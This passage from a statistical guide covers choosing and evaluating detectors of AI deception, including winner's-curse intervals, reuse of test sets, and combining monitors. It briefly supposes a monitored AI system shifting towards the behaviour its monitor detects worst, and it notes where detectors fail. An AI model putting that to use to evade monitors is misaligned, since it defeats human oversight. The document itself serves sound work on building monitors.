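where s is the standard error on the full data, here 0.037. The factor √2 appears because half B has half as many transcripts. If the winner on half A leads by 0.10 on half B, the interval runs from −0.003 to 0.203.

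This method requires only that the two halves be independent and that the ordinary interval be valid for a single detector. It still works if the deployer chose partly by judgement, or tried 500 candidates on half A without recording how many.

The main drawback of choosing on half of the data is that the choice is worse. In the JOBSTART simulations, it lowered the average true effect of the chosen site by 26%. Cross-fitting recovers some precision, but *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of corrections for randomised experiments, found that cross-fitted intervals can contain the true value too rarely in small samples.

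### Intervals that cover every candidate at once

Another remedy is to make the intervals wide enough that all 16 are probably correct together. The winner's interval is then correct too, whichever candidate wins. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the K candidates:

x ± z × s, where z is the 1 − 0.05/(2K) quantile of the standard normal distribution

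With K = 16 candidates, z is 2.955, so the half-width is 0.109 and the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.209. K must count every candidate the deployer scored, including those left out of the report.

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible correlation between errors. A bootstrap of the largest deviation uses the actual correlation and gives slightly narrower intervals:

1. Resample the transcripts as in the earlier simulation of equally good detectors, and compute how far each candidate's lead over the default moved from its original value.
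2. Divide each change by that candidate's standard error and record the largest of the 16 absolute values.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the 95th percentile, c.
4. Report x ± c × s for the winner.

In the example, c is about 2.85, so the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.205. A deployer who decided in advance to report only a lower limit can leave out the absolute values in step 2. This reduces c to about 2.58 and raises the lower limit to 0.004, just above zero.

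*Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) applies a related bootstrap to several prediction models at once, so that the bound remains valid for the model selected. The method fails when all the values to be resampled are identical, for instance when a model got every test example right. A detector that separates a small test set perfectly causes the same problem, because its AUC is 1 in every resample.

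Simultaneous intervals do not depend on how the deployer chose among the candidates, so readers of a published table can use them to pick a detector for their own reasons. But they stay just as wide when one candidate is far ahead and selection has little effect. Zrnic and Fithian, in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), address this by concentrating the correction on candidates near the top.

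### Conditional and hybrid intervals

A conditional interval uses the size of the winner's lead over the runner-up. A detector with a small lead may have won only because of a lucky error, whereas one with a large lead would have won even with bad luck, so its interval needs little correction.

Andrews and colleagues first find the lowest score, t, at which the winner would still have won. If all the estimates have the same standard error and a correlation of ρ,

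t = x − (lead over runner-up) / (1 − ρ)

The lead is divided by 1 − ρ because the winner's estimate shares part of its error with the others. When the winner's estimate falls by 0.01, the others fall by ρ × 0.01 on average, so the lead shrinks by only (1 − ρ) × 0.01. In the example, ρ is 0.5 because all the differences share the default's error. With the winner at 0.10 and the runner-up at 0.06, the lead is 0.04, so t is 0.10 − 0.04/0.5 = 0.02.

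The winner's estimate can only have been t or higher, so its distribution is a normal curve cut off below t. The limits of the interval are the two values of μ for which

P(N ≥ x) / P(N ≥ t) = 0.025 (lower limit) or 0.975 (upper limit)

where N is a normal draw with mean μ and standard deviation s. With the runner-up at 0.06, the interval runs from 0.016 to 0.173, which is close to the ordinary one. With the runner-up at 0.09, it runs from −0.157 to 0.168. An estimate just above the cut-off is compatible with a wide range of low true values, since any of them could have produced a narrow win.

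The hybrid method limits this expansion in three steps:

1. Compute a simultaneous interval at the 99.5% level. In the example the multiplier is about 3.56, so the interval runs from −0.032 to 0.232.
2. Repeat the conditional calculation, but for each trial value of μ, consider only estimates within 3.56 standard errors of μ.
3. Use 0.0226 and 0.9774 instead of 0.025 and 0.975, to allow for the 0.5% risk that the interval from step 1 is wrong.

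The hybrid interval runs from 0.014 to 0.174 when the runner-up is at 0.06, and from −0.030 to 0.169 when the runner-up is at 0.09. It cannot extend beyond the interval from step 1.

A hybrid interval has a weaker guarantee than a conditional one. A conditional interval is right 95% of the time among the experiments that a particular detector wins. A hybrid interval is right at least 95% of the time on average over all possible winners, but may be right less often for some of them. The stronger guarantee matters if a laboratory will publish the comparison only when its own probe wins. Otherwise, Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid. They applied the methods to estimates of how well children from poor families do in different neighbourhoods. The average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide with the ordinary method, 3.58 with the hybrid and 21.46 with the conditional method.

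Both methods assume that the estimates are roughly normal, that their correlations are known or well estimated, and that the deployer chose the detector with the highest score. Normality is doubtful when AUCs are close to 1 or one class has only 20 examples. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a one-sided version of the hybrid for people who need only a lower limit.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep the stronger guarantee but avoid very wide intervals by adding randomness to the choice itself. For a single winner, candidate k is picked with a probability proportional to

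exp(score of k / (τ × σ)), with τ = q / ln K

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and q limits the average loss in measured score to q × σ. If σ is 0.037 and q is 1, the top scorer is 20 times as likely to be picked as a candidate 0.04 behind, and about twice as likely as one 0.01 behind. Because the probabilities are known exactly, they replace the sharp cut-off at t with a gradual one.

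In simulations with normal data and three winners, the older conditional intervals were about 2 to 5.5 times as long as the new method's. Splitting the data gave intervals of similar length to the new method's but chose clearly worse options. The new method cannot correct a comparison in which someone has already picked the top scorer, and a deployer has to accept that its draw will sometimes select a runner-up.

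### Shrinking the winner towards the average

Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the average of all candidates, by an amount that depends on how much of their spread is noise:

shrunk estimate = α × x + (1 − α) × average, with α = real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

Suppose the 16 measured leads average 0.02 and have a standard deviation of 0.037. Noise that the candidates do not share accounts for half of the observed variance, so its standard deviation is 0.037 × √0.5 = 0.026. The other half presumably reflects real differences between the candidates, so α is 0.5 and the winner's lead of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06. The 95% interval is −0.003 to 0.123. It allows for the error in the default's own score, which shrinking towards the candidates' average cannot remove.

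The method works well if the true values resemble draws from one normal distribution and there are enough candidates to estimate its spread. It can underestimate a truly exceptional candidate, such as the only language-model judge among 15 similar probes. The intervals are also unreliable when the assumed distribution is wrong. In the neighbourhood simulations by Andrews and colleagues, supposed 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time across 50 metropolitan areas.

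### Which interval to use

| Method | Interval for a measured lead of 0.10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.027 to 0.173 |
| Split in half (lead measured on half B) | −0.003 to 0.203 |
| Bonferroni | −0.009 to 0.209 |
| Largest deviation | −0.005 to 0.205 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 0.06 | 0.016 to 0.173 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 0.09 | −0.157 to 0.168 |
| Hybrid, runner-up at 0.06 | 0.014 to 0.174 |
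| Hybrid, runner-up at 0.09 | −0.030 to 0.169 |
| Shrinkage | −0.003 to 0.123 |

The hybrid interval supports the claim that the winner beats the default when the runner-up is at 0.06, but not when it is at 0.09. The Bonferroni interval does not establish an improvement in either case, but it indicates that a loss of more than 0.009 is unlikely. The deployer should choose the interval method before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable row of this table would be another selection that the intervals do not correct for.

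If switching from the default has no drawbacks, the top-scoring detector is still the best guess, even when the interval for its gain includes zero. Berman and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of the winner's estimate from regret, the true performance lost by not installing the best option. To minimise regret, they recommend using all the data and choosing the option with the highest raw score. Corrections matter for forecasting the winner's performance or deciding whether its gain is large enough to justify switching.

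In their simulations, mostly with two treatments and 20 to 100 people, no method was best for every purpose. For reliable intervals, they recommend splitting when the options are tied and the ordinary interval when one is far ahead. In between, they recommend the hybrid or their own method, which uses empirical likelihood and first tests whether the options are tied. In simulations calibrated to a commercial platform for online experiments, their method was best for intervals, cross-fitting was best for removing bias in the winner's estimate, and shrinkage was best for keeping the average squared error small.

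A deployer does not know how close the candidates are, so the hybrid is a sensible default for the top scorer. Berman and colleagues found it too cautious in some of their tests, but their alternative is guaranteed only when the gap between candidates stays fixed as the sample grows. Andrews and colleagues warn that such methods can fail near a tie even in very large samples. The alternative is also designed for averages and would need adapting to AUC. Splitting the data is preferable when transcripts are plentiful or nobody recorded how the choice was made. Simultaneous intervals are better for a published table from which others will choose.

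### An interval for an oracle gap

The gap between an oracle and the best fixed option also needs a correction, because the same data determine which option is best. Shihab and colleagues constructed such an interval for language models, where the oracle counts a question as correct if any model answers it correctly. For K models and 95% confidence:

1. Compute a 97.5% interval for the oracle's accuracy. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities and needs no normal approximation.
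2. Compute an interval for each model's accuracy at the level 1 − 0.05/(2K). With eight models this is 99.69%.
3. For the lower limit of the gap, subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the oracle's lower limit. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. For the upper limit, subtract the highest lower limit of any model from the oracle's upper limit.

The oracle's interval is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the eight model intervals is wrong is also at most 2.5%. All nine intervals are therefore correct at least 95% of the time, and when they are, the true gap lies between the two limits. This holds however the models' errors are correlated.

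On ARC-Challenge, the oracle got 291 of 300 questions right and the best model got 262, a gap of 0.097 in accuracy. The confidence interval for accuracy is 0.940 to 0.988 for the oracle and 0.807 to 0.924 for the best model. This gives an interval for the gap of 0.016 (0.940 − 0.924) to 0.181 (0.988 − 0.807). The naive interval for the gap, calculated as if the best model had been fixed in advance, is 0.066 to 0.136.

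The lower limit was above zero on all four benchmarks in the main study. In a smaller pilot with four models and 100 or 150 questions per task, only one of three gaps survived:

| Pilot task | Measured gap | Naive interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.100 | 0.053 to 0.153 | 0 to 0.225 |
| HellaSwag | 0.260 | 0.193 to 0.333 | 0.067 to 0.441 |
| GSM8K | 0.150 | 0.080 to 0.220 | 0 to 0.394 |

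The corrected intervals are wide partly because they combine the worst case for the oracle with the worst case for the models, although both were scored on the same questions. Splitting gave a positive lower limit on all three pilot tasks, for example 0.066 on ARC-Challenge. But this is an easier test, because it compares the oracle with the model picked on the other half, which may not be the best one.

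Shihab and colleagues extended the construction to a family of selection rules by adding an interval for each rule. They applied it to 11 rules, made up of eight that always use the same model and three trained routers. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the best rule's gain over the best fixed model started at zero, so the data did not show that any rule improved on that model. The interval for the gain that none of the 11 rules captured was entirely above zero.

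Binomial intervals do not apply to AUC, but the same reasoning works with the simultaneous intervals for the 16 candidates. If all 16 contain their true values, the best candidate's true lead over the default in that scenario lies between the highest lower limit and the highest upper limit.

### One scenario or the scenarios to come

All the intervals for the winner's lead apply to one detector in one scenario. They don't measure how well the detector, or the rule that picked it, will perform elsewhere.

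The JOBSTART experiment shows that a corrected interval can be accurate for the best site without predicting the effect at other sites. Participants at the best site, in San Jose, earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections for the winner's curse hardly changed the estimate or its interval. When the US government tried the same programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the effects really differed between the two studies.

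To estimate a selection rule's average gain over future scenarios, a researcher has to treat the scenarios as the sample. Each one contributes a single number, the gain of the rule's pick over the default. For S scenarios the interval is

mean gain ± t × (standard deviation of the gains) / √S

where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, or 2.26 for ten scenarios. As noted earlier, more transcripts reduce only the measurement noise within scenarios, not the real differences between them.

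Suppose the gains have a standard deviation of 0.088, as the oracle gains of Natarajan and colleagues do, and each has a standard error of 0.037. The half-width of the interval is then:

| Scenarios | 100 bad and 100 good transcripts each | Unlimited transcripts each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

With ten scenarios, a rule with a mean gain of 0.05 has a confidence interval from −0.013 to 0.113. Doubling the number of scenarios would narrow the interval enough to exclude zero, but even unlimited transcripts from the same ten scenarios would not.

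A common mistake is to resample transcripts while keeping the ten scenarios fixed. This gives a half-width of about 0.023 and an interval from 0.027 to 0.073. The interval is valid only for the average over those ten scenarios, so although it excludes zero, it doesn't show that the rule works on new ones.

The oracle gain of 0.108 that Natarajan and colleagues report has a t interval from 0.045 to 0.171 over their ten datasets. The interval accounts for variation between datasets but does not correct for the upward bias from picking the best probe within each. It also treats the five MASK datasets as independent. If they were counted as one scenario and the standard deviation stayed the same, the half-width would rise from 0.063 to 0.092.

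Two further problems can make the t interval too narrow. In leave-one-scenario-out tests, the versions of the rule share most of their training scenarios, so their gains are not fully independent. A researcher may also have tried several rules and reported only the best. With five rules and ten scenarios, a Bonferroni correction raises the critical t value from 2.26 to 3.25 and the interval's half-width to 0.090.

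The interval also assumes that the tested scenarios resemble a random sample of future ones. Shihab and colleagues could draw questions at random from an official test set, but nobody has a list of future kinds of deception to draw from. If the tested scenarios were the easiest to build, the interval applies only to other easily built ones.

A deployer facing one new threat needs a wider interval than the one for the average gain. The forecast interval for the gain measured in a single new scenario uses the factor √(1 + 1/S) in place of 1/√S. For the rule with a mean gain of 0.05 over ten scenarios, it runs from −0.16 to 0.26.

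## Reusing the same test scenarios

A simultaneous interval must account for every candidate the deployer scored, which is hard when each candidate depends on the results of the last. Suppose a researcher tests a probe, reads its scores, changes the prompt or the layer, and tests again. Different scores would have led to a different second probe, so a full count would also include the probes the researcher might have built.

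Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. Scores on the test set shape the next design, so the test set gradually starts to act as training data even if nobody trains on it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that this also happens across papers, since newer models inherit information about the test set from the published models they build on.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, then used half for training and reserved the other half, the holdout set, for checking. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves and classified examples by majority vote among the 500 strongest. This classifier was right on over 63% of the holdout set,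 although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new examples. Before that test, the analyst had used the holdout set only to confirm individual attributes.

Ordinary cross-validation has the same problem if the analyst uses the same data to choose a detector and to measure its gain. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem only when a program makes every choice, because the procedure cannot rerun a person's judgement in each fold.

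### How fast the error can grow

Suppose first that someone fixes k detectors before seeing any test results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for n independent examples:

P(at least one measured score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives the largest error to expect with 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n))

With k = 2,000 configurations of a probe and n = 150 examples, ε is √(ln(80,000)/300), or 0.19. A probe with a measured accuracy of 0.80 could therefore have a true accuracy of 0.61. ε grows only like √((log k)/n), and it is already 0.11 for a single configuration. With 10,000 examples, ε for all 2,000 configurations is 0.024.

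This is a limit rather than a forecast. If all 2,000 configurations had a true accuracy of 0.5 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.64 on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.85, the best would score about 0.55.

The bound applies to scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy or the share of lies caught. For AUC, a similar bound replaces n with n_b · n_g / (n_b + n_g). With 75 bad and 75 good examples, this equals 37.5, and ε rises to 0.39.

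Now suppose that each result influences the next detector. Even if the researcher learns only whether the new detector beat the old one, each answer can lead to either of two next detectors. After k answers, the researcher could have arrived at any of 2^k detectors, and the bound has to cover them all. Ten answers, for example, require the same bound as 1,024 detectors fixed in advance. Since log(2^k) is proportional to k, the error can now grow like √(k/n).

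Blum and Hardt describe an attack that achieves this growth:

1. Submit k random sets of labels.
2. Keep those that score at least 50%.
3. Submit the majority vote of the sets that remain.

Each remaining set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate measured accuracies, but the true accuracy is 0.5 throughout.

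| Random submissions | Best single one, 150 examples | Vote, 150 examples | Best single one, 10,000 examples | Vote, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

An honest researcher does something similar when they combine the detectors that did well on a test set and then report the combination's score on the same set.

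### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst check many ideas against one holdout set. The analyst can use the training set freely, but only the algorithm can access the holdout set.

1. The evaluator sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget, which is the number of overfitted detectors the algorithm will correct.
2. For each detector, the algorithm computes the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
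3. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout score plus fresh noise, reduces the budget by one and redraws part of the noise in the threshold.
5. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 0.04 and the noise is negligible. A detector with an accuracy of 0.81 in training and 0.79 on the holdout set gets the answer 0.81. One with 0.90 and 0.78 gets an answer near 0.78, which uses one unit of the budget. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution and hides the influence of any single example. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals.

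Thresholdout guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every answer is within a chosen error of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of detectors and, for large budgets, roughly with the square root of the budget. In the experiment on pure noise, it prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

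*The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a simpler scheme that gives only yes-or-no answers and works for more kinds of hypotheses.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where only the best result so far has to be accurate. The organiser chooses a step size and treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the best published error rate by more than the step size, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step size.
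3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a step size of 0.02, submissions with error rates of 0.30, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.34 would get the answers 0.30, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.26. The second contestant doesn't learn that their submission was slightly better, and the fourth doesn't learn that theirs was much worse. The method doesn't need random noise to do this.

With a suitable step size, the published best score differs from the true best by an error of order at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), no matter how contestants choose their submissions. Blum and Hardt also give a version that has no fixed step size and instead requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the paired difference. They call this rule mainly heuristic, but it kept the bias small under the voting attack with 4,000 labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as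 the usual scoring.

A contestant with several accounts weakens the Ladder's protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Why few evaluators use either method

The proven guarantees require far more data than most detector benchmarks have. The bounds above imply these sample sizes for checking 100 detectors with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence:

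| Procedure | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| All 100 detectors fixed in advance | 415 |
| Ladder with the best step size (best score only) | about 34,000 |
| A fresh test set for each detector | 41,500 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 1 | about 1.4 million |

By these figures, collecting a new test set every time would take less data than using Thresholdout. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 holdout examples and much less noise. But the proof does not cover an evaluator who relies on such settings. With 150 examples and 100 submissions, the Ladder's theorem guarantees only that the error is below about 0.64, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

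Both methods also conflict with how researchers work. They require someone to keep the labels secret, whereas most detector datasets are public. Researchers want a score for every detector, including those that failed, and they want to read the transcripts a detector got wrong. They have also been under little pressure to accept these restrictions, because reuse has often done less harm than is theoretically possible.

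### The Kaggle and ImageNet retests

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

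In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within about two percentage points and roughly as likely to be negative as positive. Among the top 10% of submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one point. A finer statistical test showed more large differences than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. The other five competitions had larger differences. Three had only 300 to 500 test examples in total, one had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, and one had not split its data properly. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the larger differences to these features rather than to reuse, and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

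In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. Models with higher original accuracy tended to lose less. If reusing the original test sets had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had seen more test results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

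*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained all but 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point ImageNet drop by correcting for a bias in how the new images were chosen. The retest had matched old and new images by how often people agreed with an image's label. These agreement rates were noisy, so some new images qualified by luck and were harder than they seemed, a form of the winner's curse.

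Recent studies mostly agree that reuse did limited harm in these settings. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harmful overfitting to the validation scores in about 60% of the automated hyperparameter searches it examined, but did find it in the rest.

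### Why detector benchmarks have less protection

Much of the protection came from the size of the test set. ImageNet models were usually tested on 50,000 images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculate that 257,397 models fixed in advance could be tested on a set of that size with every measured accuracy within one percentage point of the true value. With 150 examples, the measured accuracy of even one detector as accurate as those models has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

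Similarity between models also limited overfitting to the test set. Pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Chance affects similar models' scores in mostly the same way, so testing many of them reveals less about the test set. This protects a comparison of similar probes more than one that mixes probes and language-model judges. Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that having many classes reduces overfitting. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a detector's test set has only two.

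Detector benchmarks often have 50 to 300 examples per scenario, similar in size to the Kaggle competitions with unusually large gaps. Natarajan and colleagues used AI Liar, one of the smallest, as did Bajwa and Poesio. A dataset with hundreds of responses to a few similar prompts may be no better than the brain recordings from seven people.

On the other hand, far fewer people have tested detectors on these datasets than entered a typical Kaggle competition. Many of them also keep a change only if it clearly beats the previous best, and Blum and Hardt note that this works much like the Ladder. The risk is greatest when a program tries thousands of configurations or a team combines its top-scoring detectors.

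### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by letting users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best. In the weeks before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

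Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, a competing developer, submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing. They report in one passage that it raised the best score by about 100 points with ten variants, and in another that it raised the best score by about 50 points with 20 variants.

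The organisers disputed this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of variance. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. They also say that any company may test variants, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

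The point about overlapping intervals is correct but does not answer the criticism. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so noise alone could easily produce a difference of 17. But if a company tested 27 identical models with independent noise of that size, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. Some of the benefit of private testing can also be real, as LMArena argues, because testing helps a company find variants that are actually better.

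Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants tested at a time, for example to three. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies may still test several variants, but a score from private testing remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. These new votes largely remove the winner's curse from the final score. A fixed set of transcripts can't be corrected this way because it receives no new votes.

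### Reuse of safety benchmarks

For safety benchmarks, direct leakage is easier to document than gradual leakage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked a set of safety training data for prompts from three tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 196 appeared in the training data, 185 of them word for word. The training data also contained 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of the 200 prompts in the unsafe part of XSTest. The researchers removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting results. Anyone testing a trained detector can run the same check.

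Shorter benchmarks may increase the risk from reuse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shortens several safety benchmarks by 97% to 99%, which makes it practical to run them throughout a model's development. A cut of this size multiplies the possible error from adaptive reuse by 6 to 10 under the √(k/n) rule, and more frequent testing raises it further. The actual error may be much smaller, since the short tests reproduce the full results. But according to the paper, the same items may not remain informative for future models.

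There seems to be no equivalent of the Kaggle study for deception detectors. A retest would be easier than it was for ImageNet, because a language model can produce new transcripts on demand. Researchers could write new prompts by the original procedure, collect responses from the same model, and run old and new probes on both the original and the new transcripts. If the newer probes lose more AUC on the new transcripts than the older ones do, reuse is a likely cause. A similar loss for all the probes would suggest that the new transcripts are harder.

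### Working rules

1. Count and disclose every variant. The log should include abandoned detectors, changed prompts and layers, and any combination of earlier detectors. It should also name earlier papers whose results on the same scenarios influenced the design. The count cannot capture everything the researcher learned from the scores, but without it a reader cannot apply even the correction for a fixed list.

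2. Limit the number of queries and what each one reveals. Most development can use other scenarios. On the test scenarios, an evaluator can answer only whether a new detector beats the current best by a stated margin, and stop after the third yes. With up to 100 such checks on 150 examples, the final detector's measured accuracy is within 0.23 of the truth with 95% confidence. Without the limit on yes answers, the figure is 0.49. Rounding the scores is not enough, because the voting attack works even with rounding to the nearest 1/√n, or 0.08 for 150 examples.

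3. Keep some scenarios sealed. Someone outside the development team should hold the transcripts and labels, and release results only for the final choice. These should be whole scenarios, as in leave-one-scenario-out tests. Small sealed sets reveal only large failures. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a comparison of search systems, ranks were much less certain on 45 private queries than on 5,793 public ones. If a detector's gains vary between scenarios as much as the oracle gains of Natarajan and colleagues, its average over three sealed scenarios has a standard error of about 0.05.

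4. Retire scenarios after use. Once the team has seen a sealed scenario's results, it can use that scenario for training and development, but needs a new one for the next final test. Otherwise, a team that fails the test, adjusts its detector and tries again is back to adaptive reuse, with fewer examples than before.

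## Committing to a detector before deployment

A deployer who must choose before the results are known can match a detector to the expected scenario, use one fixed detector everywhere, or combine several. The best option depends on how often the match would be right, how bad a wrong match would be, and whether the average or the worst scenario matters more.

### How often matching has to be right

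In the running example, the right choice between A and B gains 0.1125 over the default D on average, and the wrong choice loses 0.0525. If a rule is right with the same probability p in every scenario, its expected gain over D is

p × 0.1125 − (1 − p) × 0.0525

This is positive if p is above 0.0525 / 0.165, or 32%. Using A everywhere gains 0.04, so a rule beats A only if p is above (0.0525 + 0.04) / 0.165, or 56%. A coin toss between A and B is therefore better than the default but worse than A.

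These rates are only a guide, because some mistakes lower the average more than others. A rule that is wrong in S2 and S4 averages 0.7475, slightly more than A, although it is right only half the time.

A deployer with a single threat in mind can instead estimate the probability that it resembles S1 and S2, where A's AUC averages 0.825 and B's 0.64, rather than S3 and S4, where A's averages 0.655 and B's 0.80. A is the better choice if that probability is above 44%, and B if it is lower. Even at 44%, where neither is preferable, both have an expected AUC of 0.73, so D is never the best choice on average in this example.

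Natarajan and colleagues report an oracle gain of 0.108 and a gain of 0.032 for the best single probe, but not how much a wrong pick loses. If wrong picks did as well as the default on average, matching would have to find the best probe more than 30% of the time to beat the single probe. If they lost 0.05 on average, it would have to do so more than 52% of the time. In the two checks described earlier, picking with half of the labelled examples found the other half's best probe in 45% of cases and one of its top three in 67%, while picking by name found one of the top three for half of the deception types. These rates are too close to the break-even range to show whether matching would beat the single probe. Many probes had high AUCs on the synthetic data for evasion, hoax and forgery, so a wrong pick there would have lowered the AUC only slightly.

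### When the worst scenario matters most

In an average, a gain in one scenario can make up for a loss in another. An average is therefore the wrong standard if a single missed failure would be a disaster, or if the monitored system can shift towards the behaviour its monitor detects worst.

D has the best worst-case performance, with a minimum AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for A and 0.62 for B. Matching the detector to the scenario perfectly would keep the AUC at 0.78 or above, but one mistake in any of the four scenarios lowers the minimum to 0.66 or less. A deployer who cares about the worst case should therefore match only if they are nearly certain of the scenario.

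One advantage of choosing between A and B by a secret coin toss, rather than using D, is that the expected AUC is at least 0.72 in every scenario. An opponent who doesn't know the result of the toss therefore can't lower it below 0.72 by choosing the scenario. But the deployer still ends up with one detector, and its AUC may be 0.62.

Four tested scenarios are also weak evidence about the worst case. The default deception probe did well on several datasets but scored below chance on another.

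### Averaging the scores

If running both detectors is affordable, the deployer can average their scores. The scores first need a common scale, as described for routing. Suppose that each detector's scores follow normal curves with the same spread for good and bad transcripts. The average then has

AUC = Φ( (z_A + z_B) / √(2(1 + c)) )

where z_A is the number for which Φ(z_A) equals A's AUC, and z_B is the same for B. The correlation c measures how similarly the two detectors score individual transcripts of the same class. (It is not the earlier r, which concerns errors in measured AUCs.) In S1, z_A is 1.036 and z_B is 0.306. With c = 0.5, the AUC is Φ(1.342 / 1.732), or 0.78.

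| Choice | Mean AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Default D | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A everywhere | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Matching, wrong only in S4 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Average of A and B, c = 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Average of A and B, c = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average of A and B, c = 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The average beats every fixed detector on both standards, even when A and B score transcripts very similarly. When c is 0, it also slightly beats oracle selection, because it uses evidence from both detectors and the oracle uses only one. A matching rule therefore has to be right more often to beat the average than to beat a fixed detector. It needs to be right 59% of the time if c is 0.85, and 73% if c is 0.5.

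Averaging works this well here because A and B are better than chance everywhere. A detector that is worse than chance lowers the average's score, as with the image detectors on tissue samples. On the dataset where the default deception probe scored 0.374, the best probe scored 0.697. Their average would score only 0.54 by the same formula with c = 0.5.

### Flagging when any detector fires

If any detector can raise the alarm, the false alarms add up, as in the earlier example of ten judges. With 16 independent detectors that each flag 1% of good transcripts, the combined rate is

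1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 14.9%

With 10,000 good transcripts, that is about 1,490 false alarms instead of 100. Detectors that tend to flag the same transcripts produce fewer false alarms when combined. The deception probes overlap a lot in what they flag, so their combined rate would probably be well below 15%, but measuring it requires a test on good transcripts.

To keep the total at 1% of good transcripts, each of the 16 independent detectors may flag only 0.063% of them. Such a threshold is difficult to set, since only about six of 10,000 good transcripts score above it. It is easier to put all scores on a common scale, take the highest score for each transcript, and set one threshold that flags 1% of good transcripts. This also accounts for overlap between the detectors.

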